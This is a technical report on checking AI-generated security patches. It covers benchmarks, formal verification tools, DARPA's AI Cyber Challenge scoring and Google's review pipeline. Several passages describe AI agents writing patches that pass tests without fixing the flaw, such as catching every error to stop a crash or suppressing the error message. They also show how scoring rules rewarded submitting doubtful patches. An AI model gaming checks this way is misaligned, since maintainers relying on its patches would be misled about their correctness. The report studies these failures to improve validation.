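The output comparison caught mistakes that the rest of the benchmark missed. Without it, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. For Codex, the difference came from 18 patches that failed only this comparison. The researchers read all 18 and found that every one was wrong. Comparing final outputs therefore seems to avoid the false rejections they feared from comparing internal values. They didn't report a similar review of patches that failed the project's tests.

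### Newer models

The newest models in PatchBench's published results are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 250 different repair tasks in eight languages. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder came within three percentage points.

These scores aren't comparable with PatchBench's. The agents in CWE-bench had to find the flaws as well as fix them, without being told what kind to look for. A patch passed if it blocked a set of attacks and the program still passed tests of its normal functions. The results show that strong agents can often both find and fix flaws, but not whether a patch from a newer model that passes a replay is more likely to be correct.

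CWE-bench had the same difficulty with references, because some of its early checks assumed that a patch would have the same structure as the reference patch. Its designers reviewed cases where model judges disagreed with the checks, and then replaced those checks with checks of behaviour.

### A new vulnerability has no reference patch

Passing all of PatchBench's checks doesn't prove that a patch is correct. When the researchers reviewed the accepted patches by hand, they found that 7.1% of Codex's (about nine of 126) and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the root cause in place. These patches changed the program in ways that none of the fuzzer's inputs exercised.

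An error rate of one in 14 might be tolerable for some software, but a team fixing a new vulnerability could not expect to match it with PatchBench's method, which depends on reference patches that people wrote and audited. PatchBench uses the reference patch to sort the inputs, supply the expected outputs and decide which tests count. A team that already had such a patch could merge it and would not need the AI's.

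For live use, PatchBench suggests comparing the patched program with the vulnerable version, which it calls a weaker reference. Sarker and Lahiri's results with DeepDiff give an idea of how much weaker. DeepDiff runs the vulnerable and patched programs on harmless inputs and compares the values each writes in the affected function. Sarker and Lahiri assembled 385 patches that stopped the original attack. They made 251 incorrect ones by introducing small errors into official fixes, and the other 134 were official fixes or equivalent to them.

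Running the patched program on those inputs and watching for crashes caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing it with the vulnerable version caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct ones. On this collection, DeepDiff would pass about 90 incorrect patches and 110 correct ones, so 45% of the patches that passed would be wrong. For a better patch writer, with nine correct patches for every incorrect one, the proportion would be about 5%, but DeepDiff would still reject 18% of the correct patches.

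The results depended heavily on where the harmless inputs came from. Inputs made by altering the PoC exposed only 10% of the incorrect patches. The 64% came from having a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each patch, predict where its behaviour would differ and write inputs to test the prediction. Accepting the model's predictions without running anything caught 79%, with 19% false alarms. The artificial errors may have helped, since a reversed condition is easier to spot by reading than a misunderstanding of how the program should work.

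Requiring at least 12 predicted differences before rejecting a patch eliminated the false alarms, but the model then caught only 16% of the incorrect patches. Better tools can't fully remove this trade-off, since Sarker and Lahiri traced only 29% of DeepDiff's false alarms to limitations in the comparison. They therefore treat a difference as something for a developer to investigate, and provide the input that exposed it.

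## Proving properties of a patch with formal methods

DeepDiff and the other checks described so far run a program on only some of its possible inputs. With *formal methods*, a tool translates the code into logical formulas and tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input, including those no tester thought of. The proof applies only to that property and to the tool's model of how the program runs.

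One of the photo site's faulty patches shows why it matters how a formula models the machine's arithmetic. The patch drops the minus sign from a caption length before comparing it with 64, and a random fuzzer would almost certainly miss the single value that still gets through. A tool can instead use a *solver*, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that there are none, to look for a length that passes the check and stays negative. If the formula uses 32-bit arithmetic, as the real machine does, the solver finds −2,147,483,648. If it uses ordinary whole numbers, which are never negative once they lose their minus sign, the solver proves that no such length exists, so the faulty patch appears safe. That proof is valid for ordinary whole numbers but doesn't apply to the machine that the site runs on.

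The choice of property matters just as much. A proof of memory safety would succeed for the patch that refuses every caption, because that patch never writes to the buffer and so never writes past its end.

### Re-running the analyser that raised the alarm

A *static analyser* examines code for flaws without running it. If an analyser found the flaw, the simplest formal check is to re-run that analyser on the patched code and see whether the warning has gone, as GitHub's Agentic Autofix does. *SoK*, the survey by Hu, Li and colleagues, lists older repair tools that do the same. One of them, RLFixer, re-runs a detector of resource leaks, such as files that a program opens and never closes.

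What a clean rescan proves depends on the analyser. Some analysers report every possible violation of a rule, along with many false alarms, so a clean result proves that the code follows that rule. Many others look for familiar patterns and miss some flaws. One of these might warn about the photo site because nothing compares `n` with a limit before the copy. Almost any comparison would then remove the warning, including the one that lets negative lengths through.

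*SoK* reports that static validation often misses flaws, partly because its rules are limited and tools that follow a program's paths have to stop at some depth. The survey's rescanning category also includes a tool that asks GPT-4 to inspect the patched code, which may catch mistakes but doesn't prove anything about the patch.

Rescanning requires only one more run of an analyser that has already processed the whole program, so program size is rarely an obstacle. It does not help with a flaw that the analyser never reported, such as one that only a fuzzer found.

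### Proving that a crash cannot recur

*Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger check, used in a tool called ExtractFix. The tool needs only one PoV, from which it works out a condition that rules out the crash. It then looks for a patch that makes the condition hold for every input.

Suppose the photo site offers eight filters, and each photo file states the number of the filter to apply:

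```c
int k = read_number(file);   /* filters are numbered from 1 */
                             /* the patch will go here */
int i = k - 1;               /* the array is numbered from 0 */
apply(filters[i]);           /* filters has 8 entries */
```

A PoV with `k` = 200 makes the program read `filters[199]`, and the sanitizer stops it. The method then goes as follows:

1. *State the condition that rules out the crash.* ExtractFix has a template for each common kind of crash. For an array access, the index must lie inside the array, so 0 ≤ *i* < 8.
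2. *Choose a place for the patch.* It has to be somewhere that can affect the condition and that every path to the crash passes through. The line after `k` is read qualifies.
3. *Carry the condition back to that place.* Since *i* = *k* − 1, the condition becomes 0 ≤ *k* − 1 < 8, or 1 ≤ *k* ≤ 8. This is the *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition at the patch that guarantees safety at the crash.
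4. *Ask a solver whether any input still violates it.* Take the candidate patch `if (k > 8) return ERROR;`. An input defeats it if *k* ≤ 8 and *k* is also outside the range 1 to 8. The solver answers *k* = 0, which would read `filters[-1]`.
5. *Correct the patch and ask again.* With `if (k < 1 || k > 8) return ERROR;`, an input that gets past the patch must be between 1 and 8, and an input that causes the crash must not be. The solver reports that no such number exists.

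The last answer covers all 4.3 billion values of `k`, although nobody has run the program on any of them. ExtractFix carries the condition back through longer stretches of code by *symbolic execution*, which runs the code with symbols in place of values and collects a formula for each path. ExtractFix writes its own patches, but the question in the fourth step applies equally to a patch from an AI system or a person.

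Gao and colleagues tried the tool on 56 flaws in widely used C programs. It found a correct condition for 43 and produced a patch for each of those, taking 9.46 minutes on average. The researchers found 28 of the patches equivalent to the developers' fixes. The best of three rival tools, which relied mainly on tests, produced 11 equivalent patches.

ExtractFix examines only the code between the patch and the crash. That stretch averaged about six lines and never exceeded 47, although the largest program, the video library FFmpeg, has 617,000 lines.

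### Proved patches that were still wrong

The other 15 patches either fixed the flaw only partly or changed the program's behaviour in a way that the developers' fix did not. Loops caused some of the partial fixes. ExtractFix follows a loop for only a limited number of rounds, so its proof can leave out a path that an attacker could take.

CVE-2017-7601, a flaw in the image library libtiff, shows that a patch can prevent an overflow and still behave differently from the developers' fix. The program used a number from the image file in a calculation that overflowed if the number was 63 or more. ExtractFix added a check that rejects values of 63 and above, which prevents the overflow. The developers' check rejects anything above 16. An image with a value of 30 therefore passes ExtractFix's check but fails the developers', and the crash gives no evidence of which result is right.

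A condition can even hold because the program never reaches the crash. In the GNU core utilities, a loop fills most of a buffer by repeated copying, and a final copy after the loop fills the rest. For some sizes, the final copy overlapped its own source. ExtractFix had to find a new loop condition that prevented the overlap, and Gao and colleagues note that "always true" is a formally acceptable answer. The loop then never finishes, so the program never reaches the final copy, but the loop would soon write past the end of the buffer. ExtractFix avoids such answers by preferring patches that resemble the original code, which is a sensible rule of thumb but not part of the proof.

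The tool also did far worse when others tested it. *SoK* ran it on 69 vulnerabilities of kinds that it supports. The tool produced no candidate patch for 57 of them and a correct fix for only one. A checker that so often returns no result does little harm in a pipeline, since the patch can go to a maintainer instead, but it doesn't save the maintainer much reading.

Later systems still use a crash condition but rely on a language model for the difficult step. *Agent That Debugs* (2025) restates ExtractFix's conditions in plain words. Because carrying a condition back through the code does not always work, it has a model infer what should be true at earlier lines. *ContraFix* (2026) gets its condition by comparing runs that trigger the flaw with runs that don't. Both approaches may lead to better patches, but a condition that a model guessed or a tool observed in some runs may fail on an untested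 input.

### Proving that the old and new versions agree

Proving that a patch prevents a crash doesn't show that the program's other features still work. To check that, a tool can try to prove that the patched program behaves exactly as the original did on every input the original handled safely. DeepDiff makes this comparison only on selected safe inputs.

Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, describe the ideal result in terms of two sets. The *attack surface* is the set of inputs that trigger the flaw. The *patch impact surface* is the set of inputs on which the old and new versions behave differently. In an ideal patch the two sets are identical. For the photo site's caption reader, the attack surface is every length below 0 or above 64:

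| Patch | Lengths on which behaviour changes | Compared with the attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 5,000 | 5,000 | Misses nearly all of it |
| Refuse more than 64 | Above 64 | Misses the negative lengths |
| Refuse every caption | All | Also includes the 65 safe lengths, 0 to 64 |
| Refuse negative lengths and more than 64 | Below 0 or above 64 | Identical |

To compute the impact surface, the tool uses symbolic execution to turn each version into a formula that links inputs to outputs. A solver then looks for an input on which the formulas disagree. If it finds one, the tool splits the range of inputs in half and repeats the check on each half, and it continues splitting this way, keeping every range in which the two versions provably agree. The tool may miss some inputs on which the versions agree, but it never reports agreement where they differ.

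The exactness is useful because it can reveal details that few reviewers would notice. In one FFmpeg patch, the developers added a check that refuses a count of zero or less. The tool found that the check affects only zero, though it looks as if it should affect about half of all possible values. The old code already refused negative counts because it compared the count with an unsigned number, which made C treat negative counts as very large.

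Sarker and colleagues applied the method to 90 official patches from Linux, FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. They extracted and analysed only the code around each patch, about 25 lines on average, and no program in any of their datasets was longer than 64 lines. A proof about such a fragment does not cover what the rest of the program does with the result. The search also slows down when several inputs interact, because each extra input doubles the number of pieces at every split. A faster version considers one input at a time, but it can miss conditions that link two inputs.

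The researchers also measured what share of all inputs each patch affects. Deliberately crude patches, such as ones that replace every input with a fixed safe value, changed 96.65% of inputs on average, compared with 29.03% for good patches. They suggest using this share to decide which patches need more testing, and it seems unsuited to more than that. One official Linux patch changed 87.5% of inputs, because that many had to be refused. On the photo site, the correct patch changes all but 65 of 4.3 billion lengths, so its share is almost the same as that of a patch that refuses every caption. Telling the two apart requires checking which inputs each patch changes.

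Even a perfect match doesn't determine what the program should do with an unsafe input, so the AI patch for PHP's `range(9.9, '0')` could pass this kind of proof.

Some tools compare compiled programs instead of source code. *VeriBin* uses symbolic execution to check whether a patched binary keeps the original's functionality, and labels the patch "Safe to Apply" if it does. The label doesn't mean that the patch fixes the flaw. Because the analysis is done on the binary, it accounts for any safety check that the compiler has deleted, as could happen with the LLVM patch in PVBench.

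### Verifying code against a specification

The most demanding option is to prove that a program does everything a written specification requires. Such a specification has a *precondition*, which must hold when the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it finishes. It may also list the parts of memory the program is allowed to change.

*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) presents proofs about s2n-bignum, a library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography. Its routines are written in assembly language for speed, which makes them hard to verify directly. The method instead proves that a simpler routine is correct and that the fast routine gives the same results. A general theorem then shows that the fast routine is also correct. Maintainers who change the fast routine need to redo only the proof that the two routines match.

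The proof assistant HOL Light checks every step of the equivalence proofs. The core of these proofs takes 2,629 lines of HOL Light code, and they cover individual arithmetic routines that have exact mathematical definitions. A photo site is much larger than these routines and has no such definition.

The work also covers a property that no sanitizer would detect. Cryptographic code should be *constant-time*, meaning its running time must not depend on secret data, because an attacker could otherwise work out a key by measuring the time. A routine that leaks the key this way can still return the right answer every time, so a specification that covers only the answers would pass it.

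### Letting the compiler enforce a rule

Another approach is to stop a whole class of flaw from doing damage, which removes the need to certify a separate patch for each one. Google's CodeMender agent, whose tools also include solvers, has done this in part of libwebp, a widely used image library. It added annotations for a compiler option called `-fbounds-safety` (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). The annotations specify how much memory a pointer may reach, and the compiler adds a check wherever the program might go further.

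In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, to break into iPhones without their owners touching anything. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have prevented attackers from exploiting this flaw and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of the library. That includes overflows nobody has found yet, which a patch for a known flaw is not guaranteed to stop.

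The protection has clear limits:

- The check stops the program. An attacker can no longer run code through the overflow but may still be able to crash the program at will, so someone still has to fix the flaw.
- The option enforces bounds and nothing else. It doesn't stop a program from using memory that it has already released, or from showing a private photo to a stranger.
- It covers only code with the annotations. The photo site's overrun happens inside `fread`, which belongs to the C library, so the compiler can catch it only if the library's declaration of `fread` has an annotation too.

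Adding the annotations also changes the code and can introduce errors. In one of Google's examples, CodeMender modified a function, a model judge flagged a change in the function's behavior, and the agent had to correct it. Somebody has to check the annotation changes, but only once, instead of checking a new patch for every overflow.

### Turning bug reports into properties

All of these methods need a property to check. Memory safety applies to every C program, but most other properties are specific to one program. Few projects write these down, although AI systems can now draft them.

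*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a system that reads a bug report and writes an executable property. One report concerned a bug in SymPy, the Python mathematics library, which failed to evaluate one function applied to another, such as *f*(*g*(2)). AutoCodeSherpa's property requires *f*(*g*(*x*)) to evaluate to a number for every whole number *x* in a range, whereas an ordinary test would check only the single case.

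The system then tests the property rather than proving it. A tool called Hypothesis picks many values of *x*, runs the program on each and reports any failure. As with fuzzing, a patch that passes may still fail on a value that wasn't picked. Unlike fuzzing under a sanitizer, testing a property can detect a wrong answer as well as a crash. It is also affordable on large programs, at about $1 per bug for a project of 804,000 lines.

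Kang and colleagues tested the properties on 396 patches that SpecRover, an AI repair agent, had written for ordinary Python bugs. Of these patches, 151 were correct and 245 were wrong. The researchers compared AutoCodeSherpa with single-example tests written by SpecRover and by OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent.

| | AutoCodeSherpa | OpenHands | SpecRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches that passed | 140 of 245 (57.1%) | 198 of 245 (80.8%) | 216 of 245 (88.2%) |
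| Correct patches rejected | 19 of 151 | 15 of 151 | 4 of 151 |

Checking a range of inputs caught more than twice as many wrong patches as OpenHands's tests and rejected only four more correct ones. But 140 of the 272 patches that passed were wrong, so the method is still far from sufficient for certification.

The researchers found that in 53 of those 140 cases, the property checked only that an error no longer occurred, so any patch that suppressed the error would pass. In another 51, the bug report described the faulty behaviour but not exactly what should happen instead. In the remaining 36, the patch did what the report asked but was counted as wrong because the maintainers' fix did more. If those 36 count as correct, the share of wrong patches that passed falls to about half.

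More computing power would not have helped much with any of these, since trying a million values of *x* makes no difference if the property is too weak.

### Reviewing the specification instead of the patch

The main objection to replacing human review with proofs is that someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want, which may be as hard as reviewing the patch. A machine can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody needs to trust an AI system that writes one, but it can't check a specification against what people want in the same way.

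AutoCodeSherpa's results give the objection some support. For 500 bugs, it produced 433 properties, and 73.4% of them were correct about both which inputs trigger the bug and what the program should do instead. Mistakes about what the program should do were more common, which makes sense because the system can check the triggering inputs by running the buggy program but has no correct program to show the right result. The experiment used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Stronger models would presumably do better, but they still couldn't find a requirement that nobody had written down.

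*EviRepair* (2026) describes agents that write a fuller specification before they patch a vulnerability. The specification lists the inputs that the patch must block and the behaviour that it must preserve. The system turns both lists into a table of test cases and runs them all. A separate agent then reviews the patch without seeing the patch writer's reasoning, because passing those tests isn't sufficient when "the matrix is built by the system itself". This guards against an agent defending its own work, but if the specification misses a requirement, the reviewing agent works from the same incomplete specification.

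Supporters of formal methods reply that a short specification is easier to review than a patch. This is surely true of s2n-bignum, where the specification "the output is the product of the two inputs" takes a moment to read, but the assembly code that computes the product could take an expert days to review. It is also true of a rule such as "never write outside a buffer", which people can agree on once and apply to every later patch.

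The reply is weaker for a typical security patch, which may change only a line or two, because a complete specification of how the photo site should handle captions would be longer than the fix. But nearly all of that specification would describe what the site already does, and an equivalence proof can use the old program in its place. The maintainer then has to read only the exception: "The site behaves as before, except that it now refuses captions with a negative length or more than 64 bytes." Someone who has never written C could approve that sentence, or object that the site should shorten long captions instead.

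The same kind of summary would have exposed the faulty PHP patch, because a maintainer who read "`range(9.9, '0')` now stops with an error" would have known from PHP's documentation that this was wrong. So far, the tools that can prove that such a sentence is complete have worked on code fragments of a few dozen lines.

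## How DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge scored patches without reviewers

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) lasted from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final with systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had to judge patches to programs as large as Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. Such programs are far too large for the proofs just described, so the organisers ran the patched programs instead.

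The final's 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects written in C or Java, in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the fix. A system had 12 hours to examine a whole project, or six for a proposed change to one. The final took about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their cloud accounts when the final began, so nobody could restart a crashed system or read a patch before the system submitted it.

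### Testing each patch on every team's attacks

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out how the organisers judged a patch:

1. Apply the patch to the original code and build the program. Each patch had to work alone, without the team's other patches.
2. Run the functional tests. These could include the project's own tests and new ones that the organisers wrote for the task.
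3. After the deadline, run every known PoV for the flaw. The patch had to stop all of them.
4. Audit the results after the round, with more automated checks and possibly human review.

The audit was needed partly because some of the rules call for judgement. The rules barred patches from changing the harness or the tests, which a program can check. They also barred patches from hiding a flaw in an unrealistic way, such as removing every call that releases memory to prevent a double free (releasing the same memory twice), and a person has to decide what is unrealistic. Still, no reviewer had to agree that a patch was correct for it to earn points. It had to keep to the rules, pass the functional tests and stop the attacks on at least one flaw.

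The third step was new in the final. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved with its own PoV, and the organisers tested the patch only on that PoV. This disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. In the final, a team could submit a patch without a PoV, and the organisers tested it on the PoVs from all seven teams as well as their own.

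On the photo site, one team might find the attack with a 5,000-byte caption and another the attack with a negative length. If the first team's patch refused only captions over 64 bytes, it would have passed in the semifinal, but the second team's PoV would have exposed it in the final. Other teams' PoVs therefore served as a held-out check on each patch. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the fourth-placed team's account, stresses that a patch had to be general enough to stop attacks its own team had never found.

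The strength of the cross-team test depended on how many PoVs the teams found. In an example in DARPA's guide, one flaw has five PoVs from four sources and another has only one, so for the second flaw the test is just an ordinary replay. The organisers also had to work out which PoVs belonged to the same flaw, so they compared crashes and checked which PoVs their own patches stopped.

A PoV that broke a rival's patch also lowered the rival's score, so teams had a reason to look for attacks that patches might miss. *AIxCC finals*, which the security company Trail of Bits published just before the results, describes the company's system as choosing PoVs partly for this purpose. But the contest did not give teams their rivals' patches, so this was a weaker test than P2PATCH's method, in which an agent reads the patch before attacking it. *SoK*, the 2026 study of the contest, suggests that a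 future contest could have systems attack each other's patches.

The functional tests were less independent. A system could submit a patch, learn that it had failed them, and submit a revised one without an accuracy penalty. The guide justifies this as normal practice, since developers also revise their patches when a project's tests fail. But it means the tests were not held out, even where the systems could not read them.

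### The price of a wrong patch

A patch was worth up to 6 points and a PoV up to 2. DARPA (2025) wanted patching to carry three times the weight of finding a flaw. Both values fell steadily during the task and reached half at the deadline:

value = full value × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

A patch that arrived three hours into a 12-hour task was therefore worth 6 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 5.25 points. A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a bug report was valid. If it correctly paired a PoV with the patch for the same bug, it earned a bonus of half their combined value, up to 4 points.

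The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the system's counted submissions (including PoVs, patches, pairings and judgements on bug reports) that were accurate. If half are wrong, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the system loses only about 6% of its points.

Team Atlanta, which won, calculated the multiplier for itself and for Theori, the security company that came third. Theori's *r* of 0.444 gives a multiplier of 1 − 0.556⁴, or about 0.904. Team Atlanta's *r* of 0.913 gives 0.9999, which is almost no penalty. These calculations use each team's overall accuracy, whereas the contest applied the rule to each task separately. According to *SoK*, Theori actually lost 7.2% of its points, which dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second prize was $1.5 million more than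 third.

So the penalty could matter in a close contest, but a system still had every reason to gamble. Suppose it has earned full marks on one task for a PoV, a patch and the pairing of the two, which makes 12 points from three accurate submissions. It then submits some wrong patches as well:

| Wrong patches added | Share accurate (*r*) | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 12.00 |
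| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 11.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 11.25 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.802 | 9.63 |

The first wrong patch lowers the score by 0.05 points, while a correct patch for another flaw would have added 6. Submitting a patch is therefore worthwhile if it has even a 1% chance of being right. After three wrong patches, submitting another is worthwhile if its chance is above about 8%.

A team that merges patches without reading them needs very different odds. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the team should merge a patch only when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong patch does ten times as much harm, the team should merge only patches with more than a 91% chance of being right.

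The mild penalty makes sense because, as *SoK* explains, the points reflect how much of a developer's time a submission saves or wastes. That assumes a developer will look at the patch, so a wrong one only takes some time to read and reject. A high score is evidence that a system would be useful to a maintainer who reviews its work, but much weaker evidence that it could be used without a maintainer.

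### The flaws found and patched

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. In one place it gives this as 68% of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 and about 80% of the 54 found. In the semifinal, the systems patched 25%.

*SoK* breaks the results down by flaw, and its figures also total 43. The finalists patched 27 of the 36 flaws that at least one of two general-purpose agents could patch in a later experiment, plus 16 that neither agent could. No single system came close to 43. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, had 31 patches accepted.

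The two sources differ more on flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 patches, when it announced the results in August 2025. *SoK* counts 25, of which the systems patched 12. Most of the gap is probably because DARPA counted flaws that were then being reported to the projects' maintainers, while *SoK* counts every distinct flaw in the contest's records, including lesser faults such as memory leaks.

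All these totals come from the contest's own scoring, in which a "patched" flaw is one with a plausible patch. The number of flaws with a correct patch may be smaller.

The ranking is also a poor guide to patch quality. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, but *SoK* attributes most of the difference to reliability. Wireshark's test programs filled about a terabyte of disk space, which may be why two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug.

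### Wrong patches that passed every test

*SoK* also measured how often a patch passes the build, the PoV and the functional tests but is still wrong. It tested two general-purpose agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Atlantis that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. It did not use the finalists' systems for this measurement. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

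For each of the 63 planted flaws, the agents received a PoV, the sanitizer's report and the crash stack. They had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches in each. Two security experts then checked the patches that passed all the automated tests.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every automated test | 53 | 57 |
| Wrong, according to the reviewers | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |
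| Cost of the language model | $119.53 | $221.69 |
| Time spent on review | One person-week | One person-week |

*SoK* describes these as counts of patches, but they look more like counts of flaws. Subtracting the wrong ones leaves 33 and 31, the same numbers of flaws that the study reports each agent could patch. The study counts a flaw as patched by an agent if any of the three runs succeeded. If the table counts flaws this way too, the share of individual patches that were wrong could have been higher than it suggests.

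The reviewers found five kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | In PDFBox, a library for PDF files, a patch stops an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds and leaves the reason it never ends. |
| Incomplete fix | In libexif, which reads photo metadata, a patch corrects one place that calls a faulty memory function but not the function itself. |
| Changed behaviour | In libavif, an image library, a patch stops the crash but gives pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours. |
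| New bug | In systemd, which manages services on Linux, a patch removes a call that releases memory, so the program leaks it. |
| Missing knowledge of the field | In Wireshark, a patch confuses the length that a packet claims to have with the length that the program has verified. |

Better automated checks could have caught some of these mistakes. Comparing the old and patched versions of libavif on ordinary pictures would probably reveal the wrong colours, and some sanitizers report memory leaks if a test reaches the code that leaks. The Wireshark mistake is harder to catch. It resembles the photo site's original flaw, where the code trusts a length supplied by the uploader, but spotting it requires knowing which of the program's many lengths can be trusted.

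The functional tests in this experiment were unusually good because the organisers could add their own tests to the projects' existing ones. Even so, about two in five of the patches that passed were wrong. The agents' patches had to stop only the reference PoVs for each flaw, so the cross-team PoVs might have exposed some of the wrong ones. Newer models would also do better, as Team Atlanta's 2026 results on the same flaws show.

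If a person-week is 40 hours, the experts spent about 45 minutes reviewing each result. The finalists' systems also took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but review was slower overall because a system could work on dozens of flaws at once.

### Scored accuracy and the finalists' own checks

*SoK* also gives each finalist's patch accuracy during the contest and the checks each system ran on its own patches. All seven systems built the patched program and, if they had a PoV, replayed at least one. All except BugBuster also ran the project's tests.

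| System and team | Patches counted | Scored accuracy | PoVs tried before submission | Fuzzing after the patch | Model judge | Patches with no PoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 37 | 83.8% | All it had | No | Yes | No |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 24 | 79.2% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | No | No | No |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 63 | 31.7% | All it had | No | No | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain) | 60 | 23.3% | Up to 5 | 25 seconds, if no PoV | If no PoV | Yes |
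| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | 5 minutes | Yes | No |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 4 | 75.0% | All it had | No | No | No |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 3 | 33.3% | One | No | No | Yes |

Atlantis's 16.2% of inaccurate patches and the 37.7% that reviewers rejected from Claude Code measure different things, though *SoK* compares them and calls both "semantic incorrectness". The first is the share of patches that the contest's scoring rejected, and the second is the share that people rejected after the patches had passed automated tests. Any wrong patch that passed the contest's tests counts as accurate in the first figure, so some of Atlantis's 31 accepted patches may also be wrong. Atlantis later did much worse on PatchBench's full set of checks than on replay alone. The finalists patched 16 flaws that neither general-purpose agent could, so they may well have been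 better at patching, but we can't tell from these percentages by how much.

Scored accuracy can also make a system look worse than it was. Under DARPA's rules, a patch counted as inaccurate if it did not build, if it did not fully stop the attacks on any flaw, or if the organisers chose a different patch from the same team for the same flaw. FuzzingBrain's own limit was five patches per flaw. If it submitted five correct patches for one flaw, one would count as accurate and four as inaccurate. Patches that failed the functional tests counted as neither.

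This matters for the two lowest figures among the busier systems, 31.7% and 23.3%. *SoK* reports that most of the invalid patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and suggests that the systems wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. But it also says its accuracy table excludes duplicates, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It is therefore unclear how many of the rejected patches were faulty.

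The researchers think Shellphish's 100% likely reflects strict filtering, such as the five minutes of fuzzing, and the particular flaws the system patched, rather than a solution to the problem of wrong patches. The score also covers only 11 patches, and a system whose patches pass 76% of the time would get 11 out of 11 about one time in 20.

#### Which checks helped

According to *SoK*, the more accurate systems each used several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch, or a language model to criticise the work. These are sensible precautions, but the contest is weak evidence for any one of them because the seven systems differed in almost everything else and nobody has run them with one check removed at a time. RoboDuck tried every PoV it had and still came out at 31.7%.

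The model judge in Atlantis checked whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair. Artiphishell's judge checked for patches that were superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. FuzzingBrain used a similar check only when it had no proof of vulnerability (PoV).

Team Atlanta relied on proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) but still calls a patch that passes a PoV replay only "likely correct". It gives the example of a bad patch that wraps a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw.

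#### Patches without a PoV

Three systems submitted patches for flaws that they suspected but had not managed to trigger. They had no attack to replay, so they could check only that the program still built and passed its tests, and perhaps ask a model for its opinion. All three held these patches back for a while:

- RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its PoV-based patches had done. Trail of Bits, going by interviews with the teams, reported that it would submit up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a PoV.
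- FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had gone, and submitted at most three per task.
- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Atlantis could also write patches without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), but Team Atlanta turned the feature off after a long debate and tests on its own benchmark. This protected the team's accuracy, although under the scoring rule it could have made a fair number of mistakes with little penalty. By Team Atlanta's count, Theori's approach produced three correct patches without a PoV.

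A PoV isn't always necessary for a good repair. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had planted five buffer overflows in one long function, all with the same mistake. Three systems fixed some of these flaws without a PoV for them, although two of the three only wrote patches when they had some PoV to start from. They had recognised the pattern and corrected every instance at once. The cross-team test could confirm these fixes because other teams or the organisers had PoVs for the remaining overflows.

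#### The time that checking takes

Every extra check also used time that a system could have spent on other flaws. Team Atlanta found that validating one patch could take more than ten minutes on nginx, a web server, and hours on some larger programs. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw so that it could handle dozens of tasks at once. For one Wireshark flaw, building the program took most of those 30 minutes, and the system ran out of time before it had a working patch. When the researchers later ran one of its agents without the contest's time pressure, the agent was able to patch the same flaw.

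## How Google combines automated checks with human sign-off

In DARPA's contest, a team lost points for a wrong patch, but nobody was going to rely on the patched program. Google runs similar checks on software that people use every day. In every version of this work that Google has described, a person approves each patch before it is added to the official code, though patches now go through far more automated checks first than they did in 2024.

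### Two rounds of review in 2024

Nowakowski and Keller (2024), in *AI-powered patching*, describe a pipeline for bugs that sanitizers had found in Google's own C, C++, Java and Go code. Developers had already merged this code, so the bugs did not hold up new work and tended to wait longer for a fix. The pipeline had five steps:

1. A service ran tests with sanitizers during off-peak hours and kept the report of each failure.
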